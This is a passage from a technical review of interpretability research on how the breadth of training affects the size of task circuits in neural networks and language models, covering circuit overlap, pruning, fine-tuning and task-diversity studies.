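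Some whole components also seem to be specialised. When Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared for every prompt, those in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit mattered mainly for addition. Ablating them removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, the corresponding sets were no more task-specific than the full circuits.

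In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 14 MLP layers and three heads. One head is mainly an attention sink at the start of the text. Another, in layer 15, directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in IOI prompts. It seems to be a general-purpose head that finds the relevant words, which would make it an example of orderly reuse. But this interpretation is based on its attention pattern on 16 prompts per task, and nobody has tested its role with an intervention like the one in GPT-2 Medium.

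Li and Subramani set the size of each prompt's circuit in advance, so their results are weak evidence of how large a circuit has to be. Changing the scoring method also changed the circuit more than changing the task did. On a scale where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical circuits, the circuits that two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average. With edge attribution patching alone, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

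### After the final stage of training

Li and Subramani also examined ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about four trillion tokens. Two of them come from alternative versions of a short final stage, each with about 51 billion tokens of curated data and a falling learning rate. At each checkpoint, they measured the circuit's *necessity*, comparing it with a random set of components of the same size and types:

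$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

The necessity of the IOI circuit was between 50% and 70% from nine billion tokens to the end of the main stage, but between 9% and 13% after the final stage. Meanwhile, accuracy rose from 38% to 98% on multiple-choice colour questions and from 2% to 37% on addition.

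One possible explanation is that the model developed more ways to do IOI, similar to the backup heads in GPT-2 small, so ablating one of them hurt performance less.

The ablated circuit may also have become less complete. It included only components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95% of the prompts. At a smaller circuit size, the share of each prompt's circuit that met this standard fell from 19–26% late in the main stage to 7% after the final stage. If different prompts came to rely on different components, the shared ones would matter less, even if the model was no better at compensating for ablation.

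A third possibility is that the random ablations became more harmful. Suppose the intact model gets every prompt right, and ablating the circuit leaves 30% accuracy. Necessity is then 60% if ablating the random set leaves 90% accuracy, but only 12% if it leaves 42%, although the circuit is equally important in both cases. This is a concern for OLMo-2-1B, which has only 272 heads and MLP layers. After the final stage, ablating random components lowered its accuracy on the colour questions from 93–98% to 38–63%. Checking each ablated accuracy for IOI separately would show whether the same thing happened there.

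The drop can't be attributed to a change in breadth, because the data, the learning rate and the amount of training all changed together, and curated data may reward more or fewer skills than the earlier text did. The circuits were also already becoming less consistent across prompts during the main stage. Consistency was highest in the first 32 billion tokens and fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion.

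### Several mechanisms in one circuit

If a model handles different prompts in different ways, a search that averages over all the prompts may combine several mechanisms into one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first demonstrated this by mixing addition with entity binding, a task that gives the locations of several objects and asks what a particular box contains. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using each task alone and then an equal mixture. In the table, a faithfulness of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with everything ablated.

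| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works for both tasks, but it is largely a combination of the two single-task circuits. Of its connections, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the faithfulness scores could easily mistake this combination for a single mechanism.

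Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, grammar or subject matter of the prompts. For example, an IOI prompt might mention three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task, 136 pairs in all across three models.

In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit was faithful on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one circuit was, and in 7, neither was. Counting each direction separately, 172 of the 272 tests (63%) succeeded, so a circuit usually works on another variant of its own task, but failures are common.

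A circuit counted as failing if its faithfulness was lower than that of the variant's own circuit by more than the estimated sampling noise, so some shortfalls may be small, but others are very large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and only 0.27 on prompts that asked for the eighth. The totals also depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. For a simpler task, continuing a repeated sequence, all nine pairs worked in both directions.

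For IOI in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs worked in both directions. Nainani and colleagues found that the same 26 heads handle both ordinary and altered prompts, with additional connections between those heads on the altered prompts. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Rai and colleagues selected connections, and two variants could use the same heads but pass information between them differently.

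One-way transfer is especially relevant to circuit size. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for adding two numbers did not work for three. The harder variant probably requires everything the easier one does, plus something more. If so, greater variety within a single task can enlarge a circuit even when the training data contains no other tasks.

It is less clear how much the search itself enlarges circuits by merging mechanisms. Rai and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections for every circuit, so the circuit from the mixture was no larger than the circuits from the separate tasks. It performed as well as they did, so the connections it left out evidently mattered little. A search for the smallest circuit might give a different result. A circuit that is faithful on both tasks must be at least as large as the smallest faithful circuit for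 either one, and it may have to be much larger.

Li and Subramani offer a hint of how much a single circuit might have to cover for IOI alone. In Gemma 2 2B, they ablated the 256 sparse autoencoder features that were important for at least half of the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own most important features, the right name became more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

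To keep mechanisms apart, Rai and colleagues group prompts before searching for circuits. They score every connection for each prompt, then group prompts with similar scores. The method cleanly separated different tasks. It also separated most of the prompts in the seven pairs of same-task variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other. For the remaining pairs, it did not consistently reveal more structure than random groups did. The method can therefore suggest where a circuit combines mechanisms, but it may miss subtler differences.

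### The same data in models of different sizes

Unlike these comparisons, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* measures how circuit size changes across models trained on the same data. It looks for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance on IOI and three other simple tasks, using Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

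Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between model size and the average number of components was 0.72 for both indirect object identification (IOI) and matching verbs to their subjects, 0.6 for choosing pronouns, and 0.9 for choosing a later year. These figures come from only a few models, and the averages include checkpoints from early in training, when a model could not yet do the task and its circuit was not very meaningful. The breadth of the training data cannot explain the trend, because all the models were trained on equally broad data.

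Circuit size also fluctuated during training, although the IOI algorithm stayed the same. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance did not collapse. The choice of checkpoint therefore matters for pretrained models, as it did for Schiffman's small networks.

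All the models in these studies had broad pretraining, and none has a counterpart with the same architecture trained on only one of the tasks. The GPT-2 Medium results come closest to showing an effect of breadth, because a network can reuse a mechanism across tasks only if it has learned more than one task. They suggest that broad training can produce general-purpose parts, but they do not show whether those parts make the IOI circuit larger. That depends on how many of the circuit's 29 heads GPT-2 Medium would still need if it had learned only the IOI task.

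## Making a narrow model: pruning, fine-tuning and training from scratch

To find out how small a circuit for a single task could be, researchers can prune from a broadly trained model everything the task doesn't need, or train a network on that task alone. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tried both in *On the creation of narrow AI*, because narrow models might be cheaper and safer than general ones. They found that networks sometimes need broader data to learn a narrow skill, and that the skills inside a trained network are often too intertwined to separate cleanly.

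### A skill that no network learned alone

Their main test uses strings of 0s and 1s, with four control bits followed by 64 task bits. Each control bit switches on its own group of four task bits. The network has to learn which bits are in each group and output whether the groups that are on together contain an odd or an even number of 1s. Switching on one control bit at a time gives four simple tasks, each depending on four task bits. Switching on all four gives the composite task, which depends on 16.

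Suppose the four groups contain 3, 2, 1 and 1 ones. The total is 7, so the answer to the composite task is "odd". A network that can already do the simple tasks can get this answer more easily. It computes that three of the groups are odd, and three odd groups make an odd total.

Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five tasks and another 40 on the composite task alone. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks trained on all five tasks learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million. None of the networks trained on the composite task alone learned it in two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many examples of it.

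The composite task is hard to learn because a network that tracks 15 of the 16 relevant bits still gets only half the answers right, so training gets almost no signal from partial solutions. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four, and the simple tasks let the network find one group of four at a time. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer then works out whether each group is odd and the second combines the results. Consistent with this, networks with two hidden layers learned much faster than networks with one, even with the same number of weights. But 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite task, so the simple tasks must help in some other way too, perhaps just by revealing which bits matter.

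The composite task doesn't need a large circuit. If $s$ is the number of 1s among the 16 bits, the following sum is 1 when $s$ is odd and 0 when it is even:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2) - \dots - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-15)$$

This takes 16 neurons in one hidden layer, using the same method that computed XOR with two neurons. A network trained only on the composite task could also ignore the control bits, which never change in that task. A network that does all five tasks has to disregard the groups that are off, which presumably takes more neurons. So the narrow task probably allows a smaller circuit, but narrow training didn't produce one.

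Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show equally strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad body of text.

### Skills that share neurons

To test whether pruning could isolate a skill, researchers trained networks on two families of tasks, each made up of three simple tasks and their composite. The families used different task bits, so a network could in principle use separate neurons for each family.

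They scored each neuron by how much its removal changed the loss on the first composite task, then removed the lowest-scoring neurons first. Accuracy fell quickly, but another 1,000 training steps on that task restored it. Since 1,000 steps are too few to learn the task from scratch, part of the mechanism must have survived. But in many networks, some of the second composite skill was recoverable too, and some neurons mattered for tasks in both families. How entangled the two skills were depended heavily on the random initialization. In some networks trained on the same tasks, pruning for the first skill permanently removed the second.

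Michaud and colleagues could reduce the entanglement with a penalty called *group lasso*, which adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors:

$$R = \sum_{\text{neurons}} \sqrt{\text{sum of the neuron's squared weights}}$$

A neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight multiplies its input by the product of the two. If both weights equal 1, the penalty is $\sqrt{2} = 1.41$. Four neurons with both weights equal to ½ together produce the same output, but their total penalty is $4 \times \sqrt{0.5} = 2.83$. The penalty therefore favours using fewer neurons. Ordinary weight decay sums the squared weights, which gives 2 for both arrangements.

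After 10,000 steps of training on the first composite task with this penalty, the networks tolerated more pruning, and the second skill did not come back at any pruning level. This shows that training can make the circuit compact, but not that it was compact beforehand, because those 10,000 steps changed the weights and did not reward keeping the second skill.

### Even digits and Python code

For a more natural task, Michaud and colleagues used the even digits from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They recorded how many neurons and training examples each of four methods needed to reach 97% accuracy on test images. Two methods pruned a general digit classifier with 2,400 hidden neurons, one with group lasso and one without. The third trained a small network from random weights. The fourth was *distillation*, in which a small network is trained to match a larger one's output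 probabilities.

For a given number of neurons, both pruning methods needed fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch. Pruning could also reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, which the other methods could not do reliably. The general network thus yielded a smaller network for even digits than narrow training did, which counts against the idea that broad training produces only large mechanisms. However, the pruned networks started with 2,400 neurons, while the others started small. A large network has many more randomly initialized neurons, and pruning can keep the ones that happen to be useful. To control for this, the comparison would need a network of 2,400 neurons trained only on even digits and then pruned.

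For language models, the test task was predicting the next token in Python files. Michaud and colleagues removed 50% to 95% of the MLP neurons and 50% to 90% of the residual stream dimensions from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, then retrained the pruned models on Python. For comparison, they trained small models of the same design, some from scratch and others by distillation from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The pruned models needed much less Python data to reach the same loss at the same size.

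They describe this result as tentative. They did not adjust the training settings to each model's size or test what the pruned models could still do outside Python. The comparison also does not count Llama's original training. That makes sense for someone who already has the model, but with that training included, the pruned models had seen far more data than the ones trained from scratch.

Removing components at random worked almost as well as removing those with the lowest estimated importance for Python. In one run, Michaud and colleagues used these estimates to remove half of Llama's neurons and a fifth of its residual dimensions. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the model matched the original loss of about 1.3. A model with the same number of components removed at random had reached 1.301 by then. Michaud and colleagues conclude that Llama has no distinct set of "Python" neurons, or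 at least none that their importance scores can identify.

The scores may partly explain this result. They are quick estimates from gradients, and on a logarithmic scale their correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.80 for neurons but only 0.05 for residual dimensions, so choosing dimensions by score was close to choosing them at random. Python is also a broad task, since a file may contain English comments, arithmetic and web addresses. And retraining can rebuild whatever pruning destroys, so the model's final size is weak evidence about the original circuit.

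### Cutting circuits out of GPT-2 small

*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) avoided that problem by not retraining. Like ACDC, its method works backwards from the output with a fixed threshold, but it ablates whole heads and MLP layers instead of connections. It permanently deletes those that barely matter and replaces each with a constant, its average output over a set of task prompts.

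They tested three tasks: IOI, choosing a later year, and predicting the third letter of an acronym. The percentages below are averages over five runs and exclude the embeddings. The component counts can be calculated from the reported figures because an MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 24 times as many weights as an attention head.

| Task | MLP layers pruned? | Parts left (approximate) | Parameters removed | Accuracy |
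|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | No | 2 heads, 12 MLP layers | 32.9% | 99.9% |
| Acronyms | Yes | 4 heads, 6 MLP layers | 63.7% | 78.6% |
| IOI | No | 20 heads, 12 MLP layers | 28.7% | 100% |
| IOI | Yes | 9 heads, 4 or 5 MLP layers | 72.3% | 96.5% |
| Later year | No | 3 heads, 12 MLP layers | 32.7% | 100% |
| Later year | Yes | 2 heads, 3 MLP layers | 82.8% | 99.8% |

By this count, some circuits in broadly trained models seem quite small. Two heads and three MLP layers are enough for GPT-2 small to choose a later year, though those three layers contain 9,216 neurons. For IOI, about nine heads give 96.5% accuracy, compared with the 26 that Wang and colleagues identified by hand. Much of this gap is probably because Wang and colleagues also aimed for completeness, whereas this method keeps only the components needed to answer correctly on fixed-length prompts.

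The constants that replace deleted components also contribute to the extracted model's accuracy. When García-Carrasco and colleagues used zeros instead on the acronym task, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20% of the parameters. Part of the reason is that later layers are tuned to typical inputs. But an average over acronym prompts could also carry the information that the prompt is about an acronym, which the full model has to work out from the prompt. If so, the extracted model skips a step that broad training made necessary, and its size understates how much GPT-2 small uses for the task.

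They also tried distillation into small networks of similar size, but these networks reached only about 2% accuracy on IOI. They attribute this to the small number of prompts, which was enough to choose components but not to train a network from scratch. This failure is therefore only weak evidence against narrow training.

Older, larger estimates of redundancy measure something else. *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) found that at least 92% of the neurons in BERT and XLNet, two early pretrained models, were redundant for any one of the tasks it tested. The test was to train a classifier on the activations of the remaining neurons. All the earlier parts of the network were kept to compute those activations, so the figure shows how few neurons are enough for a classifier, and the circuit that computes their activations could be much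 larger.

### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning a pretrained model on one task is a poor substitute for training a model from scratch on that task alone, because fine-tuning tends to adjust circuits that already formed during pretraining.

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers that had learned, among other things, to count particular letters in a string. In one experiment, the models had counted the letter a very often during pretraining and b almost never. They were then fine-tuned to count b on strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the a's as before and add one. On a string with four a's and nine b's, that method gives 5 instead of 9, and the fine-tuned models failed on strings that didn't have exactly one more b than a.

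Jain and colleagues call such an addition a *wrapper*. After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, pruning 5 to 15 neurons removed the wrapper and restored much of the ability to count a's. A higher learning rate sometimes did more lasting damage to the old skill, particularly when the two skills were only loosely related.

They saw something similar in models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned one model to stop writing plot twists and compared it with another whose training data had never included any. At first, both put a twist in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the fine-tuned model put one in 56% of its stories and the other model in 31%. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept some of the mechanisms for writing twists.

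Fine-tuning can also enlarge a circuit. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which of seven boxes. They found a circuit of 72 heads that matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82% on the same task without any training on boxes. The original 72 heads got 72% or 73% right when run alone in these versions. But a new search of the fine-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads, which included roughly all of the original ones.

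After training on narrower data, the circuit was more than twice as large. The comparison is less clear because the larger circuits belong to more accurate models, and because the search method ranks heads without setting a cut-off, so the totals depend partly on the one the researchers chose. Prakash and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in accuracy to the same mechanism having better information about each object's position, and copying activations from a fine-tuned model into the original made the original more accurate.

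Llama-7B could already do the task fairly well, which may be why its mechanism survived. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead studies arithmetic and other mathematical tasks on which pretrained models do badly. Between successive points in fine-tuning, the circuits' connections changed at two to three times the rate of their components. The paper concludes that fine-tuning rewires circuits as well as adding to them.

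That ratio partly results from how it is measured, since a component stays in the circuit as long as any of its connections does. Wang, Hu and colleagues also always kept the top 5% of connections, so the number of connections in a circuit could not change. Even so, the components mostly stayed the same as the models went from poor to good performance, which suggests that fine-tuning reuses pretrained parts even for tasks the model could not do before. GPT-2-XL is another example, because only the pretrained copy used remainders to add.

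A circuit in a fine-tuned model therefore still reflects broad training. Pretraining may account for the size of a large circuit, but it may also have supplied the parts that made a small circuit possible.

### Task diversity and learning speed

The bit-string experiment suggests that broader data can make a task easier to learn, and a theoretical result suggests the same for a much simpler kind of model. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains input-output pairs related by a hidden list of weights, which changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to predict the output for a new input.

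A "task" here is a set of directions in which the hidden weights can vary. Kwon and colleagues compared training on two overlapping tasks with training on one task that covers all the directions of both. Let $\kappa$ be the share of each task's directions that it has in common with the other. For a one-layer model with a simplified form of attention and very small starting weights, the time needed to get past the initial plateau changes by a factor of about

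$$\frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

The factor is lowest, at 0.83, when the tasks share about 17% of their directions, which makes the plateau about 17% shorter. The plateau is 12% shorter when the tasks share half their directions, and its length doesn't change when there is no overlap.

The saving arises because the shared directions appear in both tasks, which doubles their training signal. The model learns them first, and this increases an overall multiplier that also speeds up learning of the remaining directions.

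This is evidence about learnability and has no direct bearing on circuit size. It is also weaker evidence about breadth than it seems, because the "single task" covers exactly the same directions as the other two combined and so is no narrower. In this theory, the number of tasks doesn't matter in itself. Learning speed depends only on how much the weights vary in each direction, so one task with the same uneven variation would be just as fast to learn. Kwon and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training a small GPT-2-style model on three types of function. The loss fell sooner when the model trained on all three together than on any one alone, but they again measured speed rather than the size of the resulting mechanism.

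### The tasks that allow a comparison

Researchers can compare a broad network's minimal circuit with a narrow network's only if the narrow network has learned the task. This rules out the 16-bit composite task, at least with the amount of training Michaud and colleagues used. It also rules out Park's task about crossing line segments, which no network learned when trained on it alone.

The remaining tasks are a biased sample, because they are the ones that networks can learn without help. They are probably simpler, and broad training helps less with them. Any extra machinery in the broad network therefore looks like waste on these tasks, although similar machinery might have been a necessary step towards learning the excluded ones. A survey limited to these tasks could make narrow training look better than it is, even if every circuit were measured perfectly.

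A partial remedy is to replace the single-task network with one trained on the narrowest set of tasks that works. For the bit strings, that might be the composite task plus some or all of the four simple ones. Researchers could then add unrelated tasks and see whether the composite circuit grows. They could also build a small circuit by hand, like the one with 16 neurons, to get an upper limit on the smallest possible size without training anything.

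The same difficulty could affect the missing control run for IOI. A network trained on IOI alone, with a loss only on the final name, would have to learn which words are names and how clauses fit together from one prediction per sentence, and it might fail to. If it failed, the run would show that IOI depends on other skills, but not whether those skills also account for the size of the 26-head circuit.
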